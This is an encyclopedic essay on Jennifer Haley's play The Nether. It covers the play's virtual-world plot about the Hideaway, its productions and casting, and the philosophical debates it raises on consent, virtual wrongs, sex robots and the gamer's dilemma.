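# Jennifer Haley's play The Nether and the ethics of acts against virtual beings

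## The play: its world, its plot and its reception

*The Nether* is a play by the American playwright Jennifer Haley that premiered in Los Angeles in March 2013. A detective interrogates a businessman about the Hideaway, a virtual world he has built in which adults act out the abuse and killing of children. The children are avatars controlled by other adults, and everyone involved has agreed to take part. The detective knows in detail what happens there, but no child has come to harm, and much of the play is an argument about whether there has been a crime. Philosophers who write about video games have the same argument, as do people who have to decide what to do about sex dolls and robots that look like children.

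Haley studied acting at the University of Texas, took a master's degree in playwriting at Brown University and, according to American Theatre, spent thirteen years as a web designer. Her play *Neighborhood 3: Requisition of Doom* (2008) had already dealt with a video game and the suburb around it. In *Living Out Our Imagination*, an interview with Rizzolo (2014), she traced *The Nether* to advice from her teacher at Brown, the playwright Paula Vogel, to write what you hate. Haley hated television police procedurals, in which the bad guy is in custody after forty minutes. In 2010 she started writing one for the stage, planned as a ten-minute play. She gave it a suspect who had done something online, then asked herself what was the worst thing a person could do there.

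### The Nether and the Hideaway

The script gives the time only as "Soon". The internet has grown into the Nether, a network of virtual worlds, or realms, which people enter with all their senses and where they can choose their age, sex and face. Citing the dialogue, Pham notes in *Jennifer Haley's The Nether* that eighty per cent of the population work in office realms and children go to school in educational ones. In the physical world, trees and grass have almost disappeared, for reasons nobody explains, and cotton and grapes are luxuries. Some people have abandoned that world to become shades, who live in the Nether full time while life support keeps their bodies alive. Detective Morris fears that a mass migration will follow. She investigates on behalf of the Nether's community, which has its own political body, laws and form of prosecution.

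Sims, the businessman, built the Hideaway as a late nineteenth-century house among trees, where four child avatars live. Guests pay to visit, and they must stay in character and not pry into anyone's real identity. Sims runs the house as Papa, an avatar with his own face. His code comes closer than anyone else's to reproducing physical sensation. This is part of the appeal, because visitors can also enjoy the wind in the leaves and other pleasures that the real world has mostly lost.

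### The plot

The play opens with Sims and Morris sitting across a table from each other. Sims wants to go home. Scenes in the interrogation room alternate with flashbacks to the Hideaway. Morris accuses Sims of rape and murder, just as if his guests had committed them in the physical world, and she wants the location of his server so that she can close the realm. Sims replies that everyone there is a consenting adult, that people should be free in their own imaginations, and that the place keeps men like him away from real children. He tells her that he has always had these urges and that no treatment will cure them.

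Morris also questions Doyle, a 65-year-old science teacher who once won a teaching award. Yeadon's (2018) dissertation, *The Nether Worlds of Jennifer Haley*, which follows the script closely, describes how, after a school reform, his job was reduced to walking from terminal to terminal, making sure that pupils were not getting round the firewall. He has little left to say to his wife or daughter. To explain his hours online, he pretends to be a professor at a virtual university, and he has put his affairs in order so that he can become a shade. Morris has a report from an agent who visited the Hideaway as Woodnut, and she threatens to show Doyle's family what he does there.

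The Hideaway scenes centre on Iris, one of the resident children. Yeadon and a director who staged the play give her age as nine, while Pham gives it as eight; nine is better supported. Iris teaches Woodnut to play jacks and explains the phonograph to him. She asks Papa for a birthday party, without success. In a quiet scene alone with her, Papa says that he has planted a real poplar sapling in his garden. She tells him that she loves him, and he hesitates.

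Woodnut grows fond of Iris, but Papa does not allow such attachments. He tests for them by requiring the guest to kill the child, who then comes back unharmed. In a public talk that Yeadon quotes, Haley called this "a way to make people complicit in the world" of the Hideaway. Woodnut kills Iris and then, in Pham's description, frantically kills her again each time she reappears.

Two revelations change how the audience understands the earlier scenes: Iris is Doyle, and Woodnut is Morris. Doyle first came to the Hideaway as a guest, in the form of his younger self, spent all his money there and stayed on as an employee playing the child. Morris, the detective who calls these acts murder, has committed them herself, against an avatar controlled by the old man she later questioned. Near the end, she admits to Sims that she loved the Hideaway and wanted to stay.

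Her hostility to the Nether goes back to her father. As Woodnut, she says that he never looked at her or touched her when she was a child, and that he became a shade. Until he died, he stayed in a single realm, a snug little room with a fireside chair, where he pictured himself as an old, shrunken gargoyle. He had marked the last stanza of Theodore Roethke's poem "In a Dark Time", which includes the question "Which I is I?" Haley never brings him on stage or explains what he was hiding from. Pham infers that he felt the same desires as Sims and shut himself away to protect his daughter. This is a guess, though the details fit it well. If Pham is right, the father dealt with those desires by giving up all company, but his isolation hurt his daughter anyway.

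Papa thinks that Iris has become too attached to him. He reminds her that the Hideaway is a business and threatens her with "boarding school", his term for dismissal. Doyle has told Woodnut that he would kill himself if he ever betrayed Papa, so Morris has been warned when she presses Doyle for information. Doyle kills himself offstage, and the audience sees only the Iris avatar, breathing mechanically with nobody operating it. In the last interrogation scene, after a string of silences, Sims gives Morris the location of the server and loses the Hideaway and his access to the Nether.

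An epilogue repeats the quiet scene between Papa and Iris, shortened but otherwise word for word, with Doyle in Iris's place. Sims gives him a cake made of ice. Doyle says "I love you", and Sims, after a hesitation, answers, "You cannot know how much I love you." Yeadon found that what had been tainted the first time was now tender and warm. The scholar Clare Brant, in an essay on virtual imagination, found it chilling, because the cake never melts and Sims keeps both the last word and control over what Doyle may know of his feelings. The lines allow either reading. Because the words and gestures are the same as before, any change in the spectator's response must come from seeing Doyle's body in place of a girl's and from knowing that he was behind Iris all along.

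### Design and casting

Morris's confession that she loved the Hideaway would make little sense if the audience could not see its appeal. For the London production, directed by Jeremy Herrin, the designer Es Devlin put the interrogation at the front of the stage, with a table, two small chairs and a tall empty space above them. Projected footage of Doyle filled that space. The Hideaway opened behind, raised and framed by close-up video of poplar leaves, so that it looked a little like a doll's house. Pham quotes Devlin as saying of the design, "It's all plastic trees and string". In Los Angeles, Adrian W. Jones had built an enormous revolving doll's house, and in New York, Laura Jellinek hid openings to a back-lit Hideaway in a plain brick wall.

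All three designs make the Hideaway beautiful and leave the interrogation room bare apart from its furniture. A spectator who looks forward to the next Hideaway scene is in something like Morris's position. Not every spectator prefers the Hideaway, however. Ramsden (2014), in *The Nether To 9 August*, asked his readers which of the two places they would rather live in and chose the bare room without hesitation.

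The casting of Iris affects the audience's judgement more directly, and people disagree about whether Haley wants a child or an adult in the part. Her production note asks for "an actress who will appear on stage as a prepubescent girl" and refers to the theatre scholar Bert States, who wrote that children on stage never quite settle into the illusion. Yeadon reads the note as a strong recommendation, but not a requirement, to cast a child. Brant reads it as advice to cast a young actress instead of a child, who would pull the audience out of the play. In Nippertown's *5 Questions with Aaliyah Al-Fuhaid* (2023), a director interviews the university student cast as Iris and is thankful that the playwright encourages casting an adult.

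Haley's own recollections support Yeadon. She told Rizzolo that casting a young actress instead of an adult playing a child "warmed the play up in an amazing way". The first one she worked with was twelve. In a talk after a London performance, she said an earlier workshop with a student of about 20 in the role had felt cold and creepy, because there is no limit to what a production can do with an adult. With a child on stage, the audience knew that nothing truly bad was going to happen. Haley apparently wanted the audience to be pulled out of the story, which Brant counts as a drawback.

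It also makes the play bearable to watch. Haley told American Theatre that the hardest moment comes early, when the audience first sees Iris alone with an older guest, in a scene that stops before anything happens. At the premiere, where a thirteen-year-old played Iris, Haley watched people squirm. Herrin ended the scene sooner than the script does. The girls who played Iris in his productions were between ten and twelve. Two shared the part at the Royal Court, and four shared it in the West End, where child labour rules required it. Many productions in continental Europe have cast visibly older actresses instead. Yeadon thinks this weakens the productions because the directors feel less restraint, the action gets rougher, and the audience no longer sees a child to feel protective of.

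The play's casting is awkward for its own argument. Sims's defence depends on no real child being involved. The theatre scholar Stowell-Kaplan, whose review of the London production Yeadon discusses, pointed out that this is only "half true" in the theatre, because a real child plays Iris. Stowell-Kaplan wondered how much of the play the child understood.

### Productions

Haley worked on the script at the Eugene O'Neill Theater Center's National Playwrights Conference in 2011. It won the Susan Smith Blackburn Prize, an award for women playwrights, in 2012, before its first full production. For two years, Woodnut appeared only in Morris's reports. Neel Keller, who directed the premiere, suggested putting Woodnut on stage. Haley resisted at first, but in WhatsOnStage's *The Nether playwright Jennifer Haley* she calls the character "the ingredient that tied everything together".

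Center Theatre Group premiered *The Nether* at the Kirk Douglas Theatre in Los Angeles. Pham dates the premiere to 19 March 2013 and other accounts to 24 March; a few previews before the official opening would explain the gap. The production won seven Ovation Awards, which honour theatre in Los Angeles. The London run, at the Royal Court Theatre, opened in July 2014, not in 2013 as some accounts say. The theatre's archive page, *The Nether*, gives the date as 18 July 2014, Brown Alumni Magazine's *Virtual and Real* (2014) lists the run as 17 July to 9 August, and the London reviews begin a week after the opening.

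Herrin's production, co-produced by the Royal Court and the company Headlong, moved to the Duke of York's Theatre in the West End early in 2015 and ran until 25 April. The play was nominated for the Olivier Award for best new play, and Devlin won the Critics' Circle award for design. MCC Theater in New York presented a separate production, directed by Anne Kauffman, from 4 February to 15 March 2015.

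The play has since been staged in more than 28 countries, according to Bhatkar's *The Nether Play Review*. Bhatkar was reviewing the Indian production, which Mohit Takalkar directed for the company Aasakta. It opened at the Prithvi Theatre in Mumbai in September 2024. The epilogue stayed with the critic at Truecopy Think, who thought the play was less about paedophilia than about love.

HuM Theatre brought *The Nether* to Singapore from 8 to 12 July 2026, in a version by Subin Subaiah. Tabla's *Sink into HuM Theatre's The Nether* describes a setting in 2045, after artificial intelligence has turned the internet into something people can step inside. The plot also seems to have changed. The synopsis on the venue's page, Esplanade's *The Nether*, begins with a real-world murder by a killer who "learned how in the Nether". Morris, the detective in Haley's script, has no such case. Adding one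 gives the detective the link between fantasy and harm that Sims denies, which makes her argument much easier. The Straits Times ran Shawn Hoo's review on 9 July under a headline that called the play "a dirty, disturbing look into online fantasies".

### Critics and the author's aims

Reviews were mostly good. The Los Angeles Times called the premiere a "daring new drama". In London, Taylor's *The Nether, Royal Court Theatre, review* (2014) praised the theatre's artistic director for "an authentically challenging piece", and Time Out's four-star review, *The Nether*, commended the producer for taking such material to the West End at all. Love (2014), in *The Nether (Royal Court)*, wrote that plays about the internet tend to be clunky and date quickly, and found this one unsettling.

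Michael Billington of the Guardian objected to the use of a real child, calling it a "cheap trick" meant to shock. Sierz, in *The Nether, Royal Court*, loved the look of the play but found it too mild and "missed the sense of real danger that a better text might have explored". The two complaints are compatible, since Billington's is about casting and Sierz's is about the writing. The casting may even have removed some of the danger Sierz wanted, if a child in the role reassures people as Haley says. Audiences tolerated the play better than she had feared. Few people walked out in Los Angeles, and at the discussions afterwards she heard women who looked to be in their seventies talking about it with great intelligence.

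Haley has given several accounts of her aims, and they do not quite agree. She told Lukowski, in *Jennifer Haley on portraying the horrors of the digital age*, that she began by playing devil's advocate for Sims's right to do something terrible in his own realm. She reasoned that it had to be very bad, because games in which players run people over were already on sale. Then she read about child avatars in the online world Second Life, and about a Japanese video game built around sexual violence, and was outraged. She could no longer see how living out such fantasies could fail to influence behaviour in the real world. Yet she also said, in a radio interview that Yeadon cites, that her research had left her able to feel empathy for a paedophile.

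During the same West End run, Haley told American Theatre almost the reverse of what she had told Lukowski: "The danger is not with content." She was worried about people spending so much time online that they neglect their lives and relationships offline, which is closer to Morris's complaint about her father than to Morris's charges against Sims. A year earlier, Haley had told Rizzolo that she wanted to push against the assumption that living in a virtual reality is necessarily bad. She did not think she answered any questions in the play.

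## Who or what a virtual act is done to

To judge whether Sims has done wrong, we first need to know who could complain of it. Iris looks like a young girl, but no such girl exists. When Woodnut kills her, the only other person involved is Doyle, who is elsewhere and unhurt.

People often conflate acts against virtual beings that have different victims, or none. In the Hideaway, an adult who has agreed to take part controls each child avatar, so the people most likely to be harmed are that adult and the guest. In an ordinary online game, a stranger may attack the avatar of someone who never agreed to it, and that user has a grievance that Doyle lacks. No person controls a program-run game character or a childlike sex robot, and nothing matters to either, so any victim must be someone else. An artificial being that could feel would itself suffer the act, as a child would. Philosophers call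 a being that others can wrong a moral patient, a term that applies to Doyle but not to a program-run game character.

The virtual characters in the play are all avatars of consenting adults, not simulated people. The Iris who keeps breathing after Doyle's suicide is the avatar he abandoned, not an artificial child. Cascade PBS (2018) blurred this distinction by describing the girls in one sentence as both avatars and "computer-generated characters". If they were only computer-generated, there would be no Doyle, and so nobody whose consent mattered or whose death could be grieved at the end.

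### The consent argument

When Sims tells Morris that everyone in the Hideaway is a consenting adult, he appeals to a statute on consensual role play. Written out, his consent argument has three premises:

1. Everyone who takes part in the Hideaway is an adult.
2. Everyone who takes part has freely agreed to do so.
3. When adults freely agree to a role play, the role play is permissible.

Sims bases his claim that everyone in the Hideaway is an adult on background checks that he calls "thorough in the extreme", in a speech that Pham quotes. Morris, a detective, gets past these checks. Sims could fairly answer that Morris is an adult, so the checks did the job he is defending, and nobody in the play finds a minor in the Hideaway. Still, children go to school in the Nether, and one successful lie about age would turn role play into the abuse of a child. This risk is a good reason for someone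 other than Sims to do the checks, but it does not show that his claim is false.

It is harder to establish that Doyle agreed freely. According to Eskens in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, most philosophers hold that consent is valid only if the person knows and understands the relevant facts, acts without coercion or other undue influence, and can weigh the risks and benefits. Doyle largely meets the conditions of knowledge and ability. He is a grown man who came to the Hideaway as a guest, so he knew what playing Iris would involve. He can also decide how much pain to feel. Pham points out that this does not rule out psychological harm, but it gives Doyle control over the violence that no real victim has.

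The argument that Doyle consents is weakest on the question of influence, because a man in his position would find it very hard to say no. By the time he plays Iris, he has no money left and little to keep him in the physical world. He loves Papa, who employs him, owns the house, plays his guardian and can dismiss him.

Sims can reasonably reply that plenty of people need their wages and fear their boss, and nobody concludes that they cannot consent to their work. Besides, Papa threatens to dismiss Iris over her attachment to him, not because Doyle has balked at anything a guest wants. These points may be enough to make Doyle's consent valid, but they do not show that Sims treats him well, since an employer can exploit someone who has validly agreed to the job.

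The Hideaway's ban on talking about life outside makes the influence harder to detect. Mulert (2026), a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, writes that careful practitioners of sexual role play discuss limits beforehand, agree on a safe word that stops the scene at once, and look after each other afterwards. These practices require people to step out of their roles and speak as themselves, which guests at the Hideaway are not allowed to do. Doyle does tell Woodnut that he would kill himself if he betrayed Papa, but an ordinary guest who heard this and kept to the rules could not ask who was speaking.

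The ban protects guests by keeping their identities secret. Morris finds out who Doyle is and threatens to tell his family, and without the ban any guest could do the same. But privacy justifies only part of the ban, because Sims could have kept names secret and still let guests drop their roles and talk.

Morris was an adult who entered the Hideaway by choice, yet in Pham's judgement she came out damaged after repeatedly killing Iris. The usual answer is that consent does not guarantee against harm. A boxer who agrees to a fight and gets hurt has no complaint against an opponent who kept to the rules. This answer works if Morris knew what she was risking, which is doubtful, because Papa demands the killing only once a guest has grown fond of the child. Morris's own conduct is open to a similar objection, because Doyle agreed to spend time with a paying guest and instead got a detective collecting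 evidence. If consent requires knowing the relevant facts, Morris caused the clearest defect in anyone's consent in the play.

Even if all the consents were valid, the last premise would still need defending. Consent removes only the complaint of the person who gives it. If the Hideaway wrongs children in general by making a pleasure of their abuse, neither Doyle nor any other adult can waive that complaint for them. Sims would answer that no child is involved and that Morris has to explain how anyone can wrong people who are not there. This is the problem of wrongs without a victim, and consent cannot solve it. The views of other users of virtual worlds give Sims little support. Danaher's *The Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault* cites a 2018 study by Reeves of users of Second Life, the online world that Haley had read about. They generally thought that adults who play children in sexual scenes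 were at the extreme edge of the acceptable or beyond it. This is evidence about the users' standards, and they could be mistaken.

### Whether the virtual is also real

Sims spends an average of fourteen hours a day in the Nether. When Morris asks what he can gain from something that isn't real, he replies, "Just because it's virtual doesn't mean it isn't real." This reply could undermine his defense elsewhere of the Hideaway as imagination, in which people should be free. If the love between Papa and Iris is real even though it happens in the Nether, then what the guests do to Iris is real too.

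The philosopher David Chalmers holds a position close to Sims's. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues for virtual realism, the view that virtual reality is a sort of genuine reality. On this view, a tree in a virtual world is a digital object that depends on physical data in a computer. It exists, has effects, and does not depend on anyone's imagination, though it is a different kind of thing from a tree in a garden. Chalmers also holds that life in a virtual world can have roughly the same sort of value as life outside one. Doyle is counting on this when he plans to become a shade.

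McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality*, reject this. They borrow from Kendall Walton, a philosopher of art who holds that a fiction is anything that serves as a prop for imagining, as a stick does when children pretend it is a sword. The data and the images on the screen exist, but they only prompt people to imagine the tree, which does not exist.

Chalmers thinks his view better explains why assaults in virtual worlds are serious. His example comes from LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world of the early 1990s. One user ran a program that took control of other users' characters and forced them into sexual scenes. Months later, one of the victims told the journalist Julian Dibbell that she had cried while writing about it. Chalmers argues that if these events were fiction, people in virtual worlds could wrong each other only in the ways they do in games and stories, which doesn't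 seem enough to explain how serious the assaults are.

Fisher, in *Emotion and Ethics in Virtual Reality*, replies on behalf of the fictionalists that neither the distress nor the wrong requires virtual objects to exist. People feel strongly about characters in novels without believing in them. A headset adds the illusion of being present and of having the avatar's body, so an attack on the avatar can terrify users before they can reflect. The effects can last. Fisher points out that virtual reality, which therapists already use to treat trauma, could also cause it.

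Fisher's reply seems right, at least for avatars. Realists and fictionalists can agree about who was hurt. The woman in LambdaMOO was real, whatever her character was, and so was the person who set out to humiliate her. Realism also doesn't support the murder charge Morris wants. If Chalmers is right, a real event takes place in a computer when Woodnut kills Iris, but Doyle is alive afterwards, and killing an avatar is a very different act from killing its user.

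Thomas Powers, another philosopher, had already argued in *Real Wrongs in Virtual Communities* (2003) that such wrongs are real. Pham quotes his reasoning that what people say, intend and achieve is real even when they act through computers, so others can judge it morally. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan (2010), Powers applied this to LambdaMOO by treating the attack as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. In his model case of a wrong, someone intentionally exploits a community's shared practice and violates its expectations and implied rules. The slides also list examples in which there is no such wrong because the intention or the community is missing.

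Powers's argument is a problem for both Sims and his interrogator. It rules out Sims's excuse that nothing in a virtual world counts. But a guest who kills Iris violates nobody's expectations, since Papa requires it, whereas Woodnut does break the community's rules.

### When the user has not agreed

In June 2018, a seven-year-old girl was playing Roblox, a platform of user-made games with cartoonish avatars, while her mother read to her. The girl showed her mother the screen, where two male avatars were simulating a sexual assault on the girl's avatar. The mother had restricted what her daughter could do on the platform. Roblox permanently banned the user responsible.

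Danaher uses the case to introduce an argument that unwanted sexual acts through avatars are serious wrongs. He counts an act as a serious wrong if it violates someone's rights or could cause them more than trivial harm. In his view, these acts violate the user's right to sexual autonomy and can cause psychological harm. They are also common. In a 2018 survey by Jessica Outlaw of more than 600 virtual reality users, 49 per cent of women and 36 per cent of men reported at least one incident of sexual harassment.

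Danaher's evidence of harm consists mainly of victims' testimony and a comparison with cyberbullying. In the Roblox case, he reports that the mother was shocked but not how the girl reacted. The argument from rights does not depend on evidence of harm. Danaher points out that the law requires proof of harm for many physical assaults but seldom for sexual offences, because the offence lies in overriding someone's will.

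Danaher considers three excuses. The first is that the act is not real, which he finds hard to take seriously when people deal with colleagues through screens all day and an email from the boss has real consequences. The second is that it is just a game. Games do suspend some moral rules, so boxers may hit each other, but sexual assault was not part of the game the girl was playing, and even rugby does not let a player deliberately break someone's neck. The third is that people who enter such places, or fail to log off, have accepted the risk. Danaher compares this to telling a rape victim that she was asking for it. Accepting this excuse would also drive people who are harassed out of spaces that everyone uses. The excuse fails anyway for a girl of seven, because a child cannot give sexual consent.

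Most countries define rape and sexual assault by physical contact, which virtual assaults usually lack. Danaher sees reason to move away from that definition and count some virtual assaults as a new kind of sexual assault, though he accepts that others may be less serious. This doesn't apply to Doyle, who agreed to play Iris, but it shows how much depends on Sims's background checks.

### Figures with nobody behind them

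A robot that feels nothing cannot consent, but nobody needs its consent. According to Eskens, this is because the robot has no moral status, meaning that it does not matter for its own sake. The fact that the robot comes to no harm is not enough to explain this, since someone can wrong an unconscious person who never finds out and is no worse off.

Mulert argues that a person who wants to act out something terrible should do it with a human partner instead of a machine. Her paper compares robots designed for simulating rape with role play in which adults agree to act out a rape. Many people condemn the use of the robots and are less troubled by the role play, yet in both cases everyone able to consent has done so. In 2025, after Australia, Canada and Britain had banned a video game that simulated rape, its developers relied on this similarity in an open letter, asking whether people who do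 such things at home with a partner should go to prison.

Mulert starts from the philosopher John Tillson's claim that acting out a wrong is disrespectful to the people who really suffer it. The disrespect counts against the act even if the act has no further effects, though other considerations may outweigh it. The virtual figure need not portray an actual person. Mulert explains in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#28 Mathilda Marie Mulert*, that on Tillson's account the disrespect is to the group the figure belongs to, such as women.

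She argues that role play can cancel the disrespect if its setting upholds what the pretended act violates. Rape violates a person's control over their own body, and partners who negotiate every limit and stop at an agreed word are respecting that control. An anti-bullying workshop in which pupils act out bullying works the same way. But a couple who act out the rape of a real, named victim still wrong that victim, however carefully they have negotiated, because she is not there for them to respect.

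A person alone with a robot has nobody to respect. Programming the robot to negotiate first would not change this, because the user would only be pretending to respect someone. So Mulert concludes that using such a robot is always wrong, but that the role play is sometimes permissible.

Mulert's argument depends on the claim that a person alone can show real disrespect but not real respect. As support, she says that someone who burns a gay pride flag in private disrespects gay people, whereas someone who raises one in private does not respect them in the same way. This claim is doubtful, because a person who tends a stranger's grave with nobody watching seems to show real respect. It is also not obvious why respect would need another person present if disrespect does not. Mulert answers that respect means recognising someone who can make claims on you, but a reader who rejects this answer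 will see much less difference between robot and role play.

She does not discuss adults who play children, but her test applies to them. Doyle's agreement and his control over pain go some way towards opposing what the Hideaway simulates if that is the violation of a person's body, but not if it is the abuse of a child, because a child is unable to agree. The second description fits better, since the guests have paid for children. Mulert also defends only role play between partners who meet as equals and have talked it through, and Papa and Iris have done neither. The willing adult behind the avatar therefore supports Sims's defence less than he supposes.

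### An artificial child that could feel

Eskens describes two grounds for moral status. One is sentience, the capacity to have experiences, especially pleasure and pain. Some philosophers add sapience, which includes self-awareness, concern for one's own future and moral understanding. An artificial child would not become a moral patient by looking like a child or by crying when someone hurt it. Eskens expected robots of the near future to behave as if they felt pleasure without feeling anything, so outward behaviour would be poor evidence of whether a robot is sentient.

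The Future of Life Institute's interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* raises the further question of whether consciousness is strictly necessary. Mulert (2025) assumes that sex robots are neither conscious nor moral patients in any other way. She says that if this assumption were false, the acts would no longer be simulations and could harm the robot directly.

Even if a feeling artificial being consented to abuse, its consent would not justify the abuse. In *Sexbots*, Mackenzie (2018) imagines a woman who orders a feeling robot with so much empathy that he will never leave her. When she starts to abuse him, he attributes it to her own suffering and forgives her. Mackenzie argues that people who create feeling beings owe them a duty of care, and that the law should recognise such beings and limit how far buyers can customise them. An artificial child built to welcome abuse would be worse,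 because its maker would have made it willing and it might understand no more of what it was agreeing to than a human child does. If Sims filled the Hideaway with such children, he could no longer claim to be keeping men like himself away from real children.

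## Whether an act can be wrong when no child is harmed

Sims complains that Morris wants to tell his guests what not to think or feel. "People should be free in their own imagination!" he says, and he wants them to have total privacy there. Morris answers, "There is a line, even in our imagination." In the passage Brant quotes, Morris also objects that the children in Sims's realm are more than pictures: "You provide the sound and the smell and the touch of them."

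Sims's imagination argument has two premises:

1. What guests do in the Hideaway happens in their own imagination.
2. People should be free from control in their own imagination.

If both are true, nobody should control what guests do in the Hideaway.

The first premise is hard to accept because a daydream is made up entirely by one person, while a guest in the Hideaway deals with other people. Doyle has his own thoughts about what is going on. Sims sets the rules, decides when a guest must kill, and spends his profits outside the Nether on luxuries such as wine made from real grapes. Morris's point about the senses is weaker, since a dream can include touch and smell and still be nobody else's business.

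In *Dark Patterns Meet the Gamer's Dilemma*, Montefiore and Formosa (2025) argue that philosophers have concentrated on the content of video games and should also judge their systems. Some of the Hideaway's faults lie in its system and have little to do with anyone's freedom to imagine. Doyle spent all his money there, and guests have to kill a child they have grown fond of.

The second premise is more plausible, but it is about control, and people can criticise what they have no right to control. In *Double-Standard Moralism*, Cecchinato (2023) argues that moral standards apply to what we imagine, but that they are looser. Audiences laugh at nuclear war in *Dr. Strangelove* and root for a murderous gangster in *The Sopranos*, and Cecchinato thinks this is permissible because much less follows from fictional events. He imagines a scientist who fills a planet with real people and makes their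 lives mirror a violent video game, so that whenever a character dies, a person dies too. Players would then have to treat the characters as carefully as they treat people, although nothing in the game had changed.

### The harm principle

Sims could drop the claim about imagination and still defend himself with the harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own physical or moral good. Later liberals extended the principle slightly. *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (Danaher, 2014) describes their position as allowing the criminal law to deal with wrongs that harm other people or seriously risk harming them, and perhaps also wrongs that offend them.

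Under Mill's harm principle, Morris may not close the Hideaway just because it is disgusting or bad for its guests. She has to show that it harms someone who has not agreed to take part. She would have a reason to close it if it led guests to abuse real children, but whether it does is a question for evidence.

Mill's harm principle only limits the use of force, so an act it protects can still be wrong. A man who sits at home gloating over his neighbour's bereavement harms nobody, but most of us would still think badly of him. Mill allowed people to argue and plead with such a man. So Sims might be entitled to run the Hideaway and still be wrong to do it.

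### The gamer's dilemma

Philosophers have mostly discussed harmless wrongs of this sort through video games. Luck (2009), in *The gamer’s dilemma*, observes that virtual murder hardly raises an eyebrow, since nobody dies, and that some would compare it to taking a pawn in chess. But no child suffers in virtual child abuse either. This leaves three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Virtual murder is permissible.
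2. Virtual child abuse is not permissible.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between them.

Danaher sets out Luck's conditions in *The Gamer's Dilemma*, a series of posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The player is a competent adult, and a program controls the victim. In the murder case, the victim also represents an adult and does not come back to life. Iris meets none of the conditions for a victim of virtual murder, because she looks like a child, Doyle controls her, and she returns unharmed.

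The Hideaway is still a useful test, because guests both abuse and kill the same avatar, Iris. One answer Luck considers is that acts against children are especially bad because children are innocent and defenceless. He replies that even if abusing a child is worse than abusing an adult, and killing a child is worse than killing an adult, it does not follow that abusing a child is worse than killing an adult. In Iris's case, this answer gives no reason to judge the two acts differently, since the victim of both is a child.

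### Attempts to find a difference

Perhaps virtual abuse makes real abuse more likely, while virtual murder doesn't make real murder more likely. Luck found the evidence for the claim about abuse weak, and people have long accused violent games of causing real violence. This explanation also makes the morality of virtual abuse depend on research findings. If virtual abuse were found to lower the risk to children, it would be permissible by this reasoning, but many people who condemn it now would still condemn it.

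A more promising difference is the player's motive. Someone can kill in a game in order to win, without any liking for killing, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose to act out child abuse without a liking for it. Luck gives counterexamples to both claims. A game could require players to abuse a guard's daughter in order to steal the Crown Jewels, and players of *Grand Theft Auto* kill passers-by when it gains them nothing.

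Cecchinato deals with these cases by separating fantasy from other kinds of imagining. For him, to fantasise about something is to imagine it actively and at length, as part of your own life, while wanting or approving of it. People who kill in games seldom do this, whereas virtual abuse has few uses besides fantasy. But a psychologist might perform the virtual abuse only to study it, and Ali (2015), in *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, gives the example of a player who plays solely to live out fantasies of murder. Cecchinato finds the player objectionable and the psychologist not particularly so.

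Sims is plainly fantasising, since he enters the Hideaway with his own face and says he has always had these desires. Morris is more like the psychologist, because she goes in to collect evidence. By the end she has killed Iris repeatedly and wants to stay, though she could love the house without loving the killing.

Cecchinato's account is too broad because it condemns both a fantasy that stays in someone's mind and one that a guest pays to act out. It is also unclear why the harmless fantasy would be wrong, since he relaxed the standards because imagined acts have such slight consequences.

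Coghlan and Cox, in *Between death and suffering*, look at what players imagine and feel. According to Montefiore and Luck's summary in *The repugnant resolution*, they argue that self-repugnance is fitting for someone who commits virtual child abuse but not for someone who commits virtual murder, and that this indicates which act is permissible. Coghlan (2025) has since tied self-repugnance to integrity, with attention to what people do when they play in private. The argument from self-repugnance matches how many people would feel, but it may be circular. If self-repugnance is fitting because the act is wrong, we still need to know why it is wrong. Self-repugnance would also be fitting for a guest who killed Iris, even though that is virtual murder.

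Other philosophers look at what the act means for a group of people. Danaher's 2014 paper draws on Stephanie Patridge, who argues that some images, such as racist caricatures, have an "incorrigible social meaning" that people in a given society cannot reasonably deny. On this view, someone who enjoys a game about sexual violence either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what such violence has done to women. Most virtual murders have no comparable meaning, but a game about lynching or genocide would, which explains why people who happily play *Grand Theft Auto* might refuse it.

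Patridge's argument seems to me the best of these at explaining the pattern of people's reactions, but it is weaker at showing that the player has done wrong. Danaher accepts that some people may be blameless for their insensitivity. Insensitivity also doesn't describe Sims very well, since he says he built the Hideaway because he knew he was a danger to children. The charge against him has to be that he wants to do to real children what he does to virtual ones, and this brings the argument back to attitude.

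In the second post of the IEET series, Danaher discusses Christopher Bartel, who argues that virtual child abuse is child pornography, while virtual murder is not. This is a real difference, but it raises Luck's question again, because we need to know why such pornography is wrong when no child took part in making it.

### Attempts to dissolve the dilemma

Another response to the dilemma is to reject one of the two judgements that create it. The philosopher John Tillson, on whose claim about disrespect Mulert relies, does this in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, where he argues that virtual murder is wrong as well. His argument doesn't depend on any effect on the player's character or behaviour, so he doesn't need to wait for the research. But accepting it would mean condemning an enormous number of ordinary players, and perhaps children who pretend to shoot each other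 with sticks.

In *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020), Ramirez distinguishes the content of a simulation from its form, and argues that the moral problem lies in simulations feeling real, whether they depict murder or abuse. This is close to Morris's complaint about sound, smell and touch. On this view, both abusing and killing Iris would be wrong. But realism cannot be the whole explanation. Danaher mentions a 1982 game in which the aim was to rape a Native American woman. It caused an outcry even though its graphics were too crude for anyone to mistake it for reality.

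A third group doubts that the judgements are moral. Montefiore and Formosa argued in 2022 that a narrow version of the dilemma survives the various solutions, but that the intuitions behind it may have no moral foundation. In *Crossing the Fictional Line*, they find writing about games more moralistic than writing about other media, and suggest that cultural and media conventions help explain why fictional sexual violence shocks people more than fictional killing. Rouillé's *Ludic resistance* (2024) applies to players an idea from the philosophy of fiction, that readers balk at imagining certain things. Both proposals could explain why most people would refuse to enter the Hideaway, but they don't settle how to judge someone who enters without reluctance.

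Montefiore, Formosa and Polito (2024), in *Extending the Gamer's Dilemma*, asked people to judge imaginary cases of fictional murder and sexual assault in different media. Boer and Montefiore, in *Killing Them Slowly*, cite this work as evidence that people's judgements depend partly on how real a fiction is and how much the player controls. They add time as another factor. In the 2005 game *The Punisher*, players can kill a character quickly or kill him slowly while he begs. Boer and Montefiore take no position on whether any gameplay is immoral, but they think the slow killing is open to criticism that the quick one avoids.

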